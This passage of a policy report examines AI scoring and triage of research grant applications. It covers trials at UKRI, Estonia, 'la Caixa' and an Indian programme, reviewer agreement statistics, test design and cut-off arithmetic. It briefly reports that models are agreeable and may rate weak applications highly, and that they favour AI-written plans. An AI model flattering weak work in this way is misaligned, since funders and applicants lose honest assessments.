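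The lab's system took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first round. On more than 200 past applications, it matched the generalists at identifying the proposals that the lab eventually funded. The test favored the generalists, because a proposal they left off the shortlist could hardly win funding. It may also have favored the AI, because a literature search could find later work by past winners, and the lab does not mention guarding against this.

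During its 2025–26 round, the lab ran its normal process and showed the AI reports to decision makers before they settled the shortlist. The reports influenced some borderline decisions and later helped staff choose expert reviewers and interview questions. The lab used safeguards that any funder could sensibly copy. It assessed the risks beforehand, told applicants about the system and let them opt out, protected their data, and kept people responsible for reviewing every proposal and making decisions. It found that the AI might change outcomes more in some fields or for some methods, but could not yet tell whether that was bias or better judgement.

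For a public funder, the main problem with a tournament is that a model choosing the "stronger" application overall also decides how much each criterion matters, even if councillors have voted on the weights. A funder could avoid this by running a separate tournament for each criterion and combining the ratings in code. The model's explanations might also reveal confidential details of a rival's proposal to an applicant who asks why they lost.

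### Choosing a model and a place to run it

Confidentiality often determines which models a funder can use. The Estonian Research Council (2025) barred reviewers from using generative AI, partly to keep applications out of models' training data, but it now plans its own trial of AI assessment. Mari Moora of the University of Tartu objects in ERR News' *Prorector* that the council has not told researchers whether the data will go to an outside provider or stay on systems the council controls.

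A funder can run a downloadable model on its own machines, which keeps applications in-house. The University of Sheffield's *Prof Mike Thelwall wins grant to use large language models* describes this arrangement for the UKRI experiment, and Thorne and colleagues also worked on isolated machines. A hosted service offers stronger models, but the funder must rely on a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping the applications or training on them.

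Computing costs rarely justify choosing a worse model. Stanford's elaborate system cost less than $3 per application, and Thorne's team produced 910 section-by-section reviews in under four and a half hours on modest hardware. Staff time for testing and checking will usually cost far more.

Local hosting makes it easier to keep using one version of the model, a practice known as version pinning. The funder can save a downloaded model and use it to rescore a disputed application two years later. If a vendor hosts the model, the funder needs a contract that names the exact version and requires the vendor to keep it available until the appeal period ends.

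Confidentiality also helps explain why most published tests used small or older models. Thelwall and colleagues tested six small downloadable models, and *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) used medium-sized ones on Swedish applications from 1994. The Portuguese schemes ran on GPT-4o. MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, built its screening test on the even older GPT-4. Wagh and Hanna report in *The Future of Grant Making* that the test was most reliable on basic, objective criteria.

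An AI scorer may favour applications written by AI. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues report the one blinded test with strong models from 2026 in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. They collected 32 one-page research plans, 8 written by people and 24 by AI models. Four scientists gave the two groups almost identical averages, 3.52 for the human plans and 3.51 for the AI plans. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the human plans 3.59 and the AI plans 4.47, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 3.47 and 4.41. Neither model favoured plans from its own maker, so buying from a different supplier would not obviously help. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a gap of about half a point.

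Liu and colleagues call this a bias towards AI writing. The AI plans may instead have fitted the rubric better, since it rewarded "coherent phases" and full lists of tools, and the gap was widest on those two aspects. The human reviewers also disagreed a good deal with one another. Either way, this is a problem for funders, because applicants could gain nearly a point by having a model write the plan. The sample was small and the plans were far shorter than real applications, so someone needs to repeat the test on full proposals.

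Other tests of strong models are less direct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. The scientists rated GPT-5.2's reviews as at least equal to the best human review in 48.6% of comparisons. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did but were less often correct. Papers describe finished work, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model can judge if a plan will succeed. Lighthouse Labs' *AI for grant, SPP evaluation screening* was a small trial of Claude models on ten applications to an internet project. The organisers warned that models are agreeable and may give weak applications high scores. They did not compare the models' scores with human ones.

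### The model's own values

Even a detailed rubric leaves some value judgments open. A criterion such as "local benefit" doesn't settle whether a project that helps 20 very poor households should score higher than one that helps 400 comfortable ones. If the funder hasn't decided, the model's training will influence the answer.

Models appear to differ in their politics. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) cites *Washington Post* tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only leading models to give neutral answers to policy questions most of the time. The vast majority of ChatGPT-5.5's answers leaned left. A US executive order directs federal agencies to choose truth-seeking and ideologically neutral models, but Frazier and Reddie say it remains unclear how much slant should rule a model out.

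One proposal is to test government models against the judgment of citizen panels. Committees would write realistic cases for each area of government and keep them secret until the test. Panels of citizens, drawn by lot to represent the people affected, would hear the facts and the competing arguments, then give a decision and their reasons. Models would receive the same material. Those whose decisions and reasons came closest to the panel's would get preference in government purchasing. A permanent commission would run the tests, with limits on how many members could come from one party.

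Frazier and Reddie raise several objections themselves. The test would reward a model for sharing the public's mistakes, and developers would train their models to pass it. On divisive subjects such as abortion, the average answer may be one that almost nobody holds, so Frazier and Reddie would instead test whether a model can present each side fairly. In technical fields, the panel's view would depend heavily on how the experts presented the facts.

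For grants, an elected body has already chosen the priorities. If a council votes to favour remote villages, the scorer should favour them even if a panel of citizens would have preferred the towns. A panel is therefore most useful for questions the rubric leaves open, and its answers could go directly into the next version.

A funder can also test the scoring for slant, which matters more to applicants than a model's answers about abortion. Staff could write one application for repairs to a community hall and submit it many times each under the names of a church, a trade union, a hunting club and an environmental group. If the hunting club, say, consistently scores lower than the others, the funder should tighten the criterion, hide the applicant's name or choose another model.

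## Testing the scores against human reviewers

Before using an AI scorer to help decide grants, the funder can run it on old applications and compare its scores with the human reviewers' scores. But reviewers often disagree about the same application, so their scores are an imprecise measure of its quality.

### How far reviewers agree

Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, examined 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), now part of UKRI. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of only about 0.2. A single negative review was associated with a drop in the chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviewers rated the proposal highly, so the choice of reviewers mattered a great deal.

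The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found much the same in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviews per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but they averaged between 3 and 5.

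Very little of the disagreement came from consistently harsh or generous reviewers. Correcting for these habits in the Norwegian scores would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application or to how one reviewer read it. This weakens the argument that AI scoring would spare applicants the bad luck of a harsh reviewer. Any benefit would have to come mainly from the AI interpreting the criteria the same way every time.

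Panel discussion can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report on a re-creation of NIH's review process, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement between individual reviewers' scores was 0.08. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between different panels, as each panel had settled on its own consensus. A funder should therefore test an AI scorer against the scores reviewers gave before they met.

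Agreement isn't always this low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found very high agreement among the experts who assessed an earlier generation of those EU fellowships. Agreement can also vary within a call. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap may be due to chance, since two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones. Even so, a funder should report a scorer's results separately for the top and bottom of the ranking.

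Noise in reviewers' scores also limits how closely any scorer can match them. If each reviewer's score is the consensus of a very large panel plus an independent error, two reviewers whose scores correlate at r each correlate with that consensus at √r. In the UKRI experiment r was 0.24, so a single reviewer would correlate with the consensus at 0.49, and the average of three reviewers at about 0.70. A scorer that reproduced the consensus perfectly would therefore correlate with the three-reviewer average at only about 0.70.

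### The UK experiment

Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on 2,267 applications to four open calls from 2023, two at the ESRC and two at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The models were Gemma 3 in four sizes and the two reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Each Gemma score was an average of up to ten runs, using a short and a long set of instructions and five wordings of the request.

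The largest Gemma model did best. Its averages had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, a figure raised by averaging the reviewers' scores, which removes some of their error. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. Its correlation with individual members of the funding panels was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panellists.

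| Call | Applications | Gemma and one reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and one panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.196 | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.512 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.198 | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.488 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.170 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 0.225 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.124 | 0.301 |

The comparison with panellists is weaker evidence against Gemma than it looks. Panellists had the reviewers' scores and comments when they gave their marks, so some of their agreement probably comes from information Gemma never received. They also marked only shortlisted proposals, which tend to be closer in quality and so harder to rank.

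A funder can use these figures to estimate how useful Gemma would be as a reviewer. Gemma's average correlation with one reviewer is 0.186, and dividing that by 0.49 gives a correlation with the reviewers' consensus of about 0.38. If Gemma replaced one of three reviewers, the combined score would correlate with the consensus at about 0.66, compared with 0.70 for three people and 0.62 for two. Gemma would therefore add roughly half as much as a third person. This assumes that its errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors and that the funder rescales its scores before combining them with the reviewers' scores.

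Rescaling is necessary because the model's scores bunched together at the high end. On the larger ESRC call, reviewers averaged 4.09 with a standard deviation of 0.83, while Gemma averaged 4.86 with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a plain average of the two, Gemma would hardly affect the order of applications. Rescaling gives the model more influence but doesn't make it more accurate. The funder can subtract the model's mean from each of its scores, divide by the model's standard deviation, multiply by the reviewers' standard deviation and add the reviewers' mean. On this call, a Gemma score of 5.11, one standard deviation above its mean, becomes 4.09 + 0.83 = 4.92.

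Thelwall and colleagues also worked out how often Gemma would pick whichever of two proposals the reviewers rated higher on average. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If p is the share in the same order and there are no ties, tau = p − (1 − p), so p = (1 + tau) / 2. Gemma's tau ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 across the calls, so it would agree with the reviewers on 57% to 61% of pairs.

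Tossing a coin would give 50%. If scores followed a bell curve, a single reviewer judged against the average of two others would get about 60%, so Gemma's result is poor mostly because the task is hard. These figures are for pairs of proposals drawn from the whole call. The model would probably do worse near the funding line, where proposals are closer in quality.

The reasoning models did no better than Gemma. They all received only two sections of each application, so the results probably understate what they could do. The experiment does not show how much a stronger model with the full application would improve on 0.26.

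### What repeated scoring adds

Averaging five Gemma scores gave a correlation of 0.24 with reviewers, and averaging ten gave 0.26. That is a small gain for twice the computing. If two runs of a model correlate at q, averaging n runs multiplies the correlation with reviewers by

√[n / (1 + (n − 1)q)].

If q is 0.5, which is about the repeat reliability of the best design in the planted-fault test, averaging five runs multiplies the correlation by 1.29 and averaging ten multiplies it by 1.35. No number of runs can multiply it by more than 1.41. Averaging can't remove errors that all the runs share.

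Varying the wording of the prompt can help by making the runs less alike. Averaging scores from different models may help for the same reason. It slightly improved the results on a set of Swedish applications, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Swedish fellowships and a neutron source

Those Swedish results come from *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, in which Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications for medical fellowships from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts'. Gemma 3 27B did best, at 0.33, when given only the title and summary. Adding the full text lowered its correlation to 0.24. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were making "pattern-based guesses" and not evaluating the proposals in any meaningful sense.

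The human benchmark in this study was much higher. Two expert panels had scored 26 of the applications, and the two panels' scores correlated at 0.62, although with so few cases the true figure could be from about 0.3 to 0.8. The experts judged people as well as projects, and in a small field they probably knew things about the applicants that the applications didn't mention.

Their scores also show why a funder shouldn't treat past reviews as correct. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used the same applications to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. A model that matched the 1994 scores perfectly would have reproduced this bias.

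*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* reports much stronger agreement at the Spallation Neutron Source, a US physics facility where scientists compete for time on instruments. Ding and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of proposals within each round, at three instruments and over 20 rounds. The correlation between the resulting rankings and the reviewers' ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically around 0.6.

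The task was probably easier because proposals were two pages long, the model received the whole text, and everyone in a round wanted the same instrument. In a British open call, by contrast, a reviewer or model may have to rank a study of prisons against one of pensions. Gemini was probably also a stronger model than those in the other two studies.

Some of the difference comes from the analysis. When two proposals tied in one ranking, Ding and colleagues broke the tie with the other ranking, which makes the two agree more. Correlations rose to at least 0.5 after they removed the 10% of proposals on which the rankings differed most, but removing the worst disagreements would raise almost any correlation. Chance could explain some of the wide range between rounds, because one instrument usually had 30 to 50 proposals per round, and with so few, chance alone can easily shift a correlation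 by 0.2.

### Running a retrospective test

Because results vary this much between programmes, a funder has to test the scorer on its own past calls. It should divide these calls into two groups before anyone writes a prompt. Staff develop the scorer on the first group, then run the finished version once on the second. Each call should go entirely into one group. Applications to the same call share reviewers, criteria and fashionable topics, so a scorer developed on half of a call will tend to look better on the other half than it would on a new call.

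At least one held-out call should be recent, because applicants' use of AI can change what reviewers' scores reflect. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found a link between AI use and success at NIH, even for the same investigators, but no significant link at the National Science Foundation.

Information about projects funded in older calls is online, so the model may have learned the outcome in training. Sandström and Thelwall think this is unlikely in their study, because models rarely seem to retain details of individual academic documents. Staff can check by giving the model a project's title and asking who led it.

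The reference scores also need improving. Jerrim and de Vries found that reviewers nominated by the applicant almost always gave high scores, which bore almost no relation to those of independent reviewers. Funders should leave out nominated reviewers' scores and pay for extra reviews of perhaps 100 applications, so that each has eight or ten reviews. When the AI's score for one of these applications differs from the original reviewers' scores, the extra reviews will give staff a better idea of which was wrong.

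The scorer should also beat a simple baseline, such as ranking applications by length or by the past success rate of the applicant's institution. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated edition of a paper by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, explains that if elite institutions generally produce more highly cited research, a system that rewarded institutional rankings could appear effective without anyone reading an application. If the scorer barely beats that baseline, it may be responding to signs of prestige, and a spreadsheet would do about as well for less money.

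For each field and applicant group, the funder should calculate the correlation between the scorer's results and the reviewers', and the difference between the average ranks they gave. It needs both because a scorer could put small firms in the right order among themselves and still rank all of them 20 places too low. Estimates for small groups will be imprecise. With 50 applications, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.14, so if the measured correlation is 0.25, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.5.

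Staff should set the pass marks before they see any results. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly registered their predictions and methods in advance. Four of their 15 predictions held up, seven showed no significant effect and four came out the opposite way. Without that record, they could easily have found a convincing explanation for every result.

If UKRI had required Gemma's agreement with reviewers to reach at least 80% of the reviewers' agreement with each other in every call, Gemma would have failed. It reached 81% and 66% on the EPSRC calls, and 89% and 77% on the ESRC calls. A manager who saw these results before choosing the threshold could have set it at 65%, and Gemma would have passed.

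| What to measure | What to compare it with | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with single reviewers | Correlation between reviewers | At least 80% of it in every held-out call |
| The same correlation for a simple baseline | The scorer's result | Scorer at least 0.10 higher |
| Average rank of each applicant group | The reviewers' average rank for that group | No more than 3 percentile points apart |
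| Scores from a second run a week later | The first scores | Nine in ten applications move less than 5 percentile points |
| Handling of unreadable files | A check by staff | Every one goes to a person |

These marks are only examples. A funder that plans to use the scorer for triage also needs a limit on how many good applications triage may screen out.

### From old calls to a shadow test

A scorer that passes can move on to a shadow test, in which it scores live applications without affecting any decision. This tests the scorer on current forms, file types and AI-written bids, and shows whether it finishes in time. The outcomes also can't be in the model's training data, because nobody has chosen the winners yet.

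Reviewers must not see the shadow scores, which could influence them, as SAGE's drafts probably did. Someone outside the grants team should keep the scores sealed until the awards are final.

The funder could then investigate the disagreements by asking new reviewers to read the 50 applications that the scorer ranked much higher than the original reviewers did, without telling them either score. Applications with unusually low marks have often been unlucky in their reviewers, so new reviewers will tend to mark them higher regardless of how the scorer ranked them. The funder therefore needs a comparison group of applications that the original reviewers marked just as low and the scorer also ranked low. If the new reviewers raise the first group's marks by more than the second's, the scorer had detected some merit that the original reviewers missed.

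Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI rejected half the applications for cybersecurity research before any person saw them. Its follow-up, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026), reports that the funder, CRANE, said after a backlash that it would look again at all the applications. The reassessment could also test the AI's decisions against human judgment if the reviewers don't know which applications the AI rejected.

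### The British and Estonian trials

UKRI has not yet published any results from its retrospective trial with the UK Metascience Unit, which uses past funding decisions as the reference.

Final funding decisions are a crude benchmark for an AI's scores. If one application in ten is funded, a model that rejects everything will match 90% of the decisions. Decisions near the funding line also depend on how much money was available that year. UKRI would learn more by comparing the AI's scores with individual reviewers' scores, as Thelwall and colleagues did.

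Their study is part of a wider project that received about £200,000 from the Metascience Unit. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* lists four roles for AI that the project set out to test: removing weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining reviewers' opinions, and scoring single criteria with specialist agents. The team also planned to measure the effects on decision times and reviewers' workload, which correlations can't show. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved.

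The Estonian Research Council is running AI on projects that experts have already evaluated and comparing the two sets of assessments. Tõnnisson, its director, told ERR News that tools developed specifically for Estonia had performed considerably worse than LLMs, so the council is using LLMs in closed environments. It hopes to draw its first conclusions before Christmas 2026.

Moora, the University of Tartu's vice rector for research, supports testing in principle. But she complains that the council's letter to researchers did not explain what task the AI would perform, how this would relate to expert review, or what criteria the council would use to judge the results. She also wants the council to analyse the effects on different fields, research traditions and methods. Tõnnisson replied that the experiment is meant to answer such questions, for example by identifying the criteria that AI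 assesses poorly.

This is a reasonable answer for an exploratory study. But if the council uses these projects to find out where AI does well, it can't also use them to prove that AI is good enough. The council will need a second set of projects and the success criteria that Moora asked for before it lets AI assist with real evaluations.

Two of Moora's other concerns are harder to test on past projects. She fears that AI will mark down original ideas. If past reviewers did the same, the scorer will appear accurate. The council could have experts pick out the unconventional proposals first and reassess them separately. She also expects researchers to tailor their applications to the algorithm. A retrospective test can't detect this, because past applicants were writing for human reviewers.

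### Whether the right projects win

Even a scorer that matched reviewers perfectly might choose projects that fail, because reviewers have limited ability to predict success. One *eLife* paper states its finding in its title: *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. Clancy is a little more positive in *What does peer review know?*, finding that peer review has some predictive value, especially among the highest-rated proposals, but that the differences in results "aren't enormous".

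At the neutron source, neither the reviewers' ranking nor the model's clearly separated the experiments that led to publications from those that didn't. Ding and colleagues used a measure on which a random ranking would average about 0.5. The reviewers' ranking scored 0.47 at one instrument and 0.51 at another, while the model's scored 0.48 and 0.54. The analysis could cover only accepted proposals, since a rejected experiment produces nothing to publish.

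A funder that uses a partial lottery can check after a few years whether the winners that the scorer ranked higher did better. These winners represent everyone in the draw, because the lottery selects them at random, regardless of score. The comparison would need many awards and a measure of success that suits the programme, such as emissions cut or papers published.

The UK Metascience Unit wants to develop AI indicators of particular qualities, such as rigour and impact. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) describes a plan by the unit's co-head, Ben Steyn, to extend earlier work on novelty to these qualities and validate each indicator in several stages. The indicators would not have to imitate reviewers' overall scores, but someone would still have to check a measure of rigour against something, which may again be reviewers'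 opinions.

Agreement with reviewers also can't show whether the money serves the elected body's priorities. Suppose that over the three years of the county council's scheme for rural firms, its assessors have tended to favour polished bids from firms near the county town. A scorer with the same preference would do well in a retrospective test. UKRI could have a similar problem, because it is also trialling criteria that give weight to each call's strategic aims. Decisions made under the old criteria may be the wrong standard for a scorer applying the new ones.

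The council can check this more directly by comparing two sets of winners from a past call, one chosen by the assessors and one by the scorer. For each set, staff add up the emissions that the firms could document and the money that would have gone to remote villages. If the scorer's winners do better on both, the council shouldn't ask its staff to make the scorer agree more with the assessors.

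## Setting a cut-off and counting the good applications it loses

A funder whose scorer has passed its tests can use it for triage, but then has to choose a cut-off. If a weak application gets through, reviewers spend a few hours on it before rejecting it. Losing a good application is much worse, because normally nobody looks again at one that falls below the cut-off.

The funder is also more likely to hear about weak applications that get through, because reviewers complain about having to read them. When the scorer screens out a good application, only the applicant complains, and most rejected applicants think their application was good. A funder that adjusts its cut-off in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it stricter.

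Officials would do better to decide in advance how bad it is to lose a good application. Suppose they judge that losing one is as bad as paying for 30 unnecessary full reviews. They should then screen out an application only if its chance of being good is below 1 in 30. Choosing that number is a policy decision, so the people who build the scorer shouldn't make it.

Few funders have set a cut-off for AI scores. DORA (2026), an initiative to reform research assessment, met with over 40 funder representatives in March 2026 and reports that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage. The best evidence on lost applications comes from a test on past proposals in India and a live system in Spain.

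### The Indian study

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of screening 959 proposals to a national research programme. A committee had already sent 323 of them to peer review and rejected the other 636. Both methods mainly used the proposals' stated objectives.

One method used a list of keywords that the researchers chose to reflect the call's preference for policy research over technology research. Software passed or rejected each proposal based on its matches. The other method used an LLM to judge, yes or no, whether each proposal's objectives fitted the call's themes. Fixed rules then excluded any proposal containing phrases explicitly outside the call's scope.

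| | Keywords | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, of the committee's 323 choices | 255 | 148 |
| Lost, of the same 323 | 68 | 175 |
| Recall | 78.95% | 45.82% |
| Let through, of the 636 the committee rejected | 115 | 96 |
| Screened out in total | 589 | 715 |

The LLM screened out more than half of the proposals the committee chose, yet it spared reviewers only 19 more weak proposals than the keywords did. It agreed with the committee on 72% of proposals, but this overall accuracy is misleading because rejecting every proposal would have achieved 66%.

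The study can't show that LLMs are worse at triage than a list of words. It doesn't name the model. The model answered yes or no, so the researchers had no threshold to loosen, and the exclusion rules could remove a proposal regardless of the model's assessment. The keyword list was made by hand for this one call, and the paper describes no separate set of proposals for testing it, so it might do much worse on the next call. Nagarajappa and colleagues say that they did not set out to benchmark models and that results may vary with the model and prompt.

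Strictness explains only part of the gap, because the LLM setup was also poor at telling the committee's choices from the rest. Under a standard bell-curve model, loosening its filter to let through 115 weak proposals, as the keywords did, would have raised its recall only to about 51%. The exclusion rules may be part of the reason, since a single stray phrase could remove a proposal that fitted the call well. I think the study gives strong reason to be wary of strict filters but little evidence of what LLMs can do. A fairer test would have the model score each proposal's fit from 0 to 100, without exclusion rules, and compare both methods at the same number of rejections.

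The committee was also screening mainly for fit with the call, so the study says little about triage on quality.

### Three models and two readers at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation uses AI to triage applications on quality. Its health research programme receives 500 to 700 applications in a typical year and funds around one in twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation and its suppliers, but they are frank about the system's mistakes.

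The foundation uses three small language models pretrained on biomedical text, two of them variants of the same model. The models don't write anything, although Science|Business calls this generative AI. They learned from the full text of past proposals and the scores from 1 to 8 that reviewers gave them, and they sort each new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class meant a score below 5.54 and the top class a score above 6.19. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. The system has no rubric, so a flag means only that the proposal resembles past ones that scored badly.

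Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to peer review as usual.

The foundation first ran the system in 2022 as a hidden trial, while every proposal also went through normal review. It went live in 2023. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives figures for the 2025 round.

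| | 2022 (trial) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 | 122 |
| Rescued by a reader | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Screened out | 86 | 63 | 76 |
| Share screened out | 16% | 13% | 11% |

The models did well in the trial. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report only one flagged proposal that reached the final interviews, where it won funding. About 80 proposals usually reach that stage, so a random 116 would have included about 17. The models had an advantage over those in the UK experiment because they were trained on the funder's own past scores, in one field and under stable criteria. The foundation could not do the same for its innovation programme, which had too few past applications and changed its form and criteria too often.

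The human readers did less well. None of the 30 proposals they rescued in the trial reached the interviews, and both readers agreed to discard the one flagged proposal that later won funding. They also discarded a later winner from the 13 proposals they received that no model had flagged. In 2023 one rescued proposal reached the interviews but was unsuccessful. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say these cases highlight the importance of the readers, which may be right in principle, but none of the 65 proposals the readers rescued in the two rounds won funding. The numbers are too small to show that the readers are useless, since only one flagged proposal in the trial went on to win.

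Both winners they discarded looked very different from what the programme usually funds. Reviewers had disagreed about the flagged one, partly because its impact seemed too local. The foundation warns its readers that the models may flag unusual ideas, but the readers had learned from the same programme what a good proposal looks like.

These mistakes have been much harder to count since the system went live, because screened-out proposals get no review score. The foundation also planned to retrain the models every year, treating screened-out proposals as further examples of the bottom class. If the models wrongly reject a certain kind of research, training on those rejections could make the next version reject it more confidently. The foundation has people curate the training data, but they may make the same mistake. Sending a random dozen flagged proposals to full review each year would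 help expose such mistakes.

### The foundation's ethical analysis

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues used the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI to judge whether the system was socially acceptable, fair and reliable. They think that having two readers keeps it within EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The models receive no personal information about applicants, and a study before the trial found no evidence of systematic bias in past selections. At a workshop after the trial, however, readers asked whether an application's text could still reveal the applicant's gender or mother tongue.

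Readers also said that knowing a proposal had been flagged might stop them approaching it neutrally. The foundation decided against hiding the flags, because readers would have to review everything properly and the system would save no work. It reminds them that wrongly confirming a rejection is worse than wrongly rescuing a proposal.

The analysis identifies two main weaknesses. First, the foundation can't properly explain why a proposal was flagged. It can, for example, recalculate the prediction without the work plan to see whether that section counted against the proposal, but this doesn't show what was wrong with the plan. Second, and more seriously, rejected applicants couldn't contest the decision or resubmit, even though the readers had checked their proposals only superficially.

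The foundation has kept the system. fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding calls, describes the same combination of an algorithm and two evaluators for the call that closed in November 2025. In *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) listed plans for better explanations, a proposal-writing assistant and public access to the algorithm, but no appeal route. Public access would let applicants find out before the deadline whether their draft would be flagged, which seems fairer than learning it afterwards, but it might also encourage them to imitate past winners.

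Some readers doubted that the savings were worth the effort for a programme of this size. In 2025, two people each briefly checked 122 proposals to spare reviewers 76 out of 714. A funder with thousands of applications would save more, but it could also lose more good ones.

### Ten thousand applications

Suppose a funder receives 10,000 applications, of which the best 1,000 deserve funding, and screens out the 3,000 with the lowest scores. If it picked the 3,000 at random, it would lose about 300 of the best 1,000. With a real scorer, the number lost depends on how closely the scores correlate with true merit.

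We can estimate the loss by assuming that merit and scores both follow bell curves, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best 10% of applications then have merit above 1.28, and the lowest 30% of scores are below −0.52. If the correlation is r, applications with merit y have an average score of ry and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance that one of them falls below the cut-off is

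Φ((−0.52 − ry) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

The best 1,000 applications have an average merit of about 1.75. When r = 0.27, an application of that merit has an expected score of 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.96. The cut-off is 1.04 standard deviations below that expected score, so the application has about a 15% chance of falling below it. Averaging this chance over all 1,000 gives 15.2%, or 152 applications.

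A rescue stage reduces the loss in proportion. If people checking the 3,000 catch half of the good ones, the funder loses 76.

| Correlation with merit | Lost from the best 1,000 | Lost if people catch half | Lost if people catch 80% | Applications screened out per good one lost, without rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 300 | 150 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.27 | 152 | 76 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.38 | 102 | 51 | 20 | 29 |
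| 0.5 | 57 | 29 | 11 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 2 | about 300 |

The 0.38 row corresponds to the best model in the UK experiment, if the reviewers' consensus is a fair measure of merit. If the funder screened out half of all applications, as CRANE did with its cybersecurity call, a scorer this good would lose about 240 of the best 1,000.

The catch rates are invented. Checking the 3,000 flagged applications for good ones would take 1,000 hours, with two ten-minute readings of each. At "la Caixa", readers rescued about a third of flagged proposals over the three rounds. At that rate, this funder would send 1,000 applications back to full review, most of them weak.

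The averages in the table also make the cut-off look safer than it is. At a correlation of 0.38, 1 in 29 of all screened-out applications is good, but among those just below the cut-off, 1 in 18 is. Officials whose limit is 1 in 30 should therefore screen out only the lowest 14%, which would lose about 30 of the best 1,000 applications.

Full review loses good applications too. By the same method, if three reviewers' average score correlates with merit at 0.70, as the UK figures suggest, funding the top 1,000 applications by that score would miss about 530 of the best 1,000. Fewer than half of the 102 lost at triage would have won funding under full review, so triage would deprive the best 1,000 of fewer than 50 awards. I think this is the best argument for triage, and people who describe every wrongful rejection as a lost award tend to ignore it.

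It is weaker if the scorer makes the same mistakes every time. An applicant who gets a hostile reviewer this year will probably get a different one next year, whereas a scorer that marks down unusual projects will reject the same applicant again. The bell-curve model treats errors as random, so it doesn't capture this. It also assumes that the scorer is equally accurate at all levels of merit. A scorer that can identify hopeless applications but can't rank good ones would lose fewer good applications than the table suggests.

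### Softer cut-offs

A single hard cut-off treats an application just below it the same as the worst one, even though a second run of the scorer might have put that application above the cut-off. Funders can make the cut-off less abrupt in several ways, and the same example shows the downside of each at a correlation of 0.38.

A funder could reject the lowest-scoring 1,000 applications without human review and have people check the next 2,000. The lowest 1,000 contain about 19 of the best applications, and the next 2,000 contain about 83. If the checkers catch 80% of those 83, the funder loses about 36 of the best applications in total, compared with about 20 if they check all 3,000. This saves a third of the checking, but rejecting 1,000 applicants by a purely automated process may be illegal.

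A funder can also reject an application only when two independent scorers both put it in their lowest 30%. If their errors are unrelated, they would agree on about 1,080 applications, including 11 of the best 1,000. A single scorer rejecting the same number would lose about 21. (Averaging the two scores and rejecting the lowest 1,080 would do slightly better still, losing about 8.)

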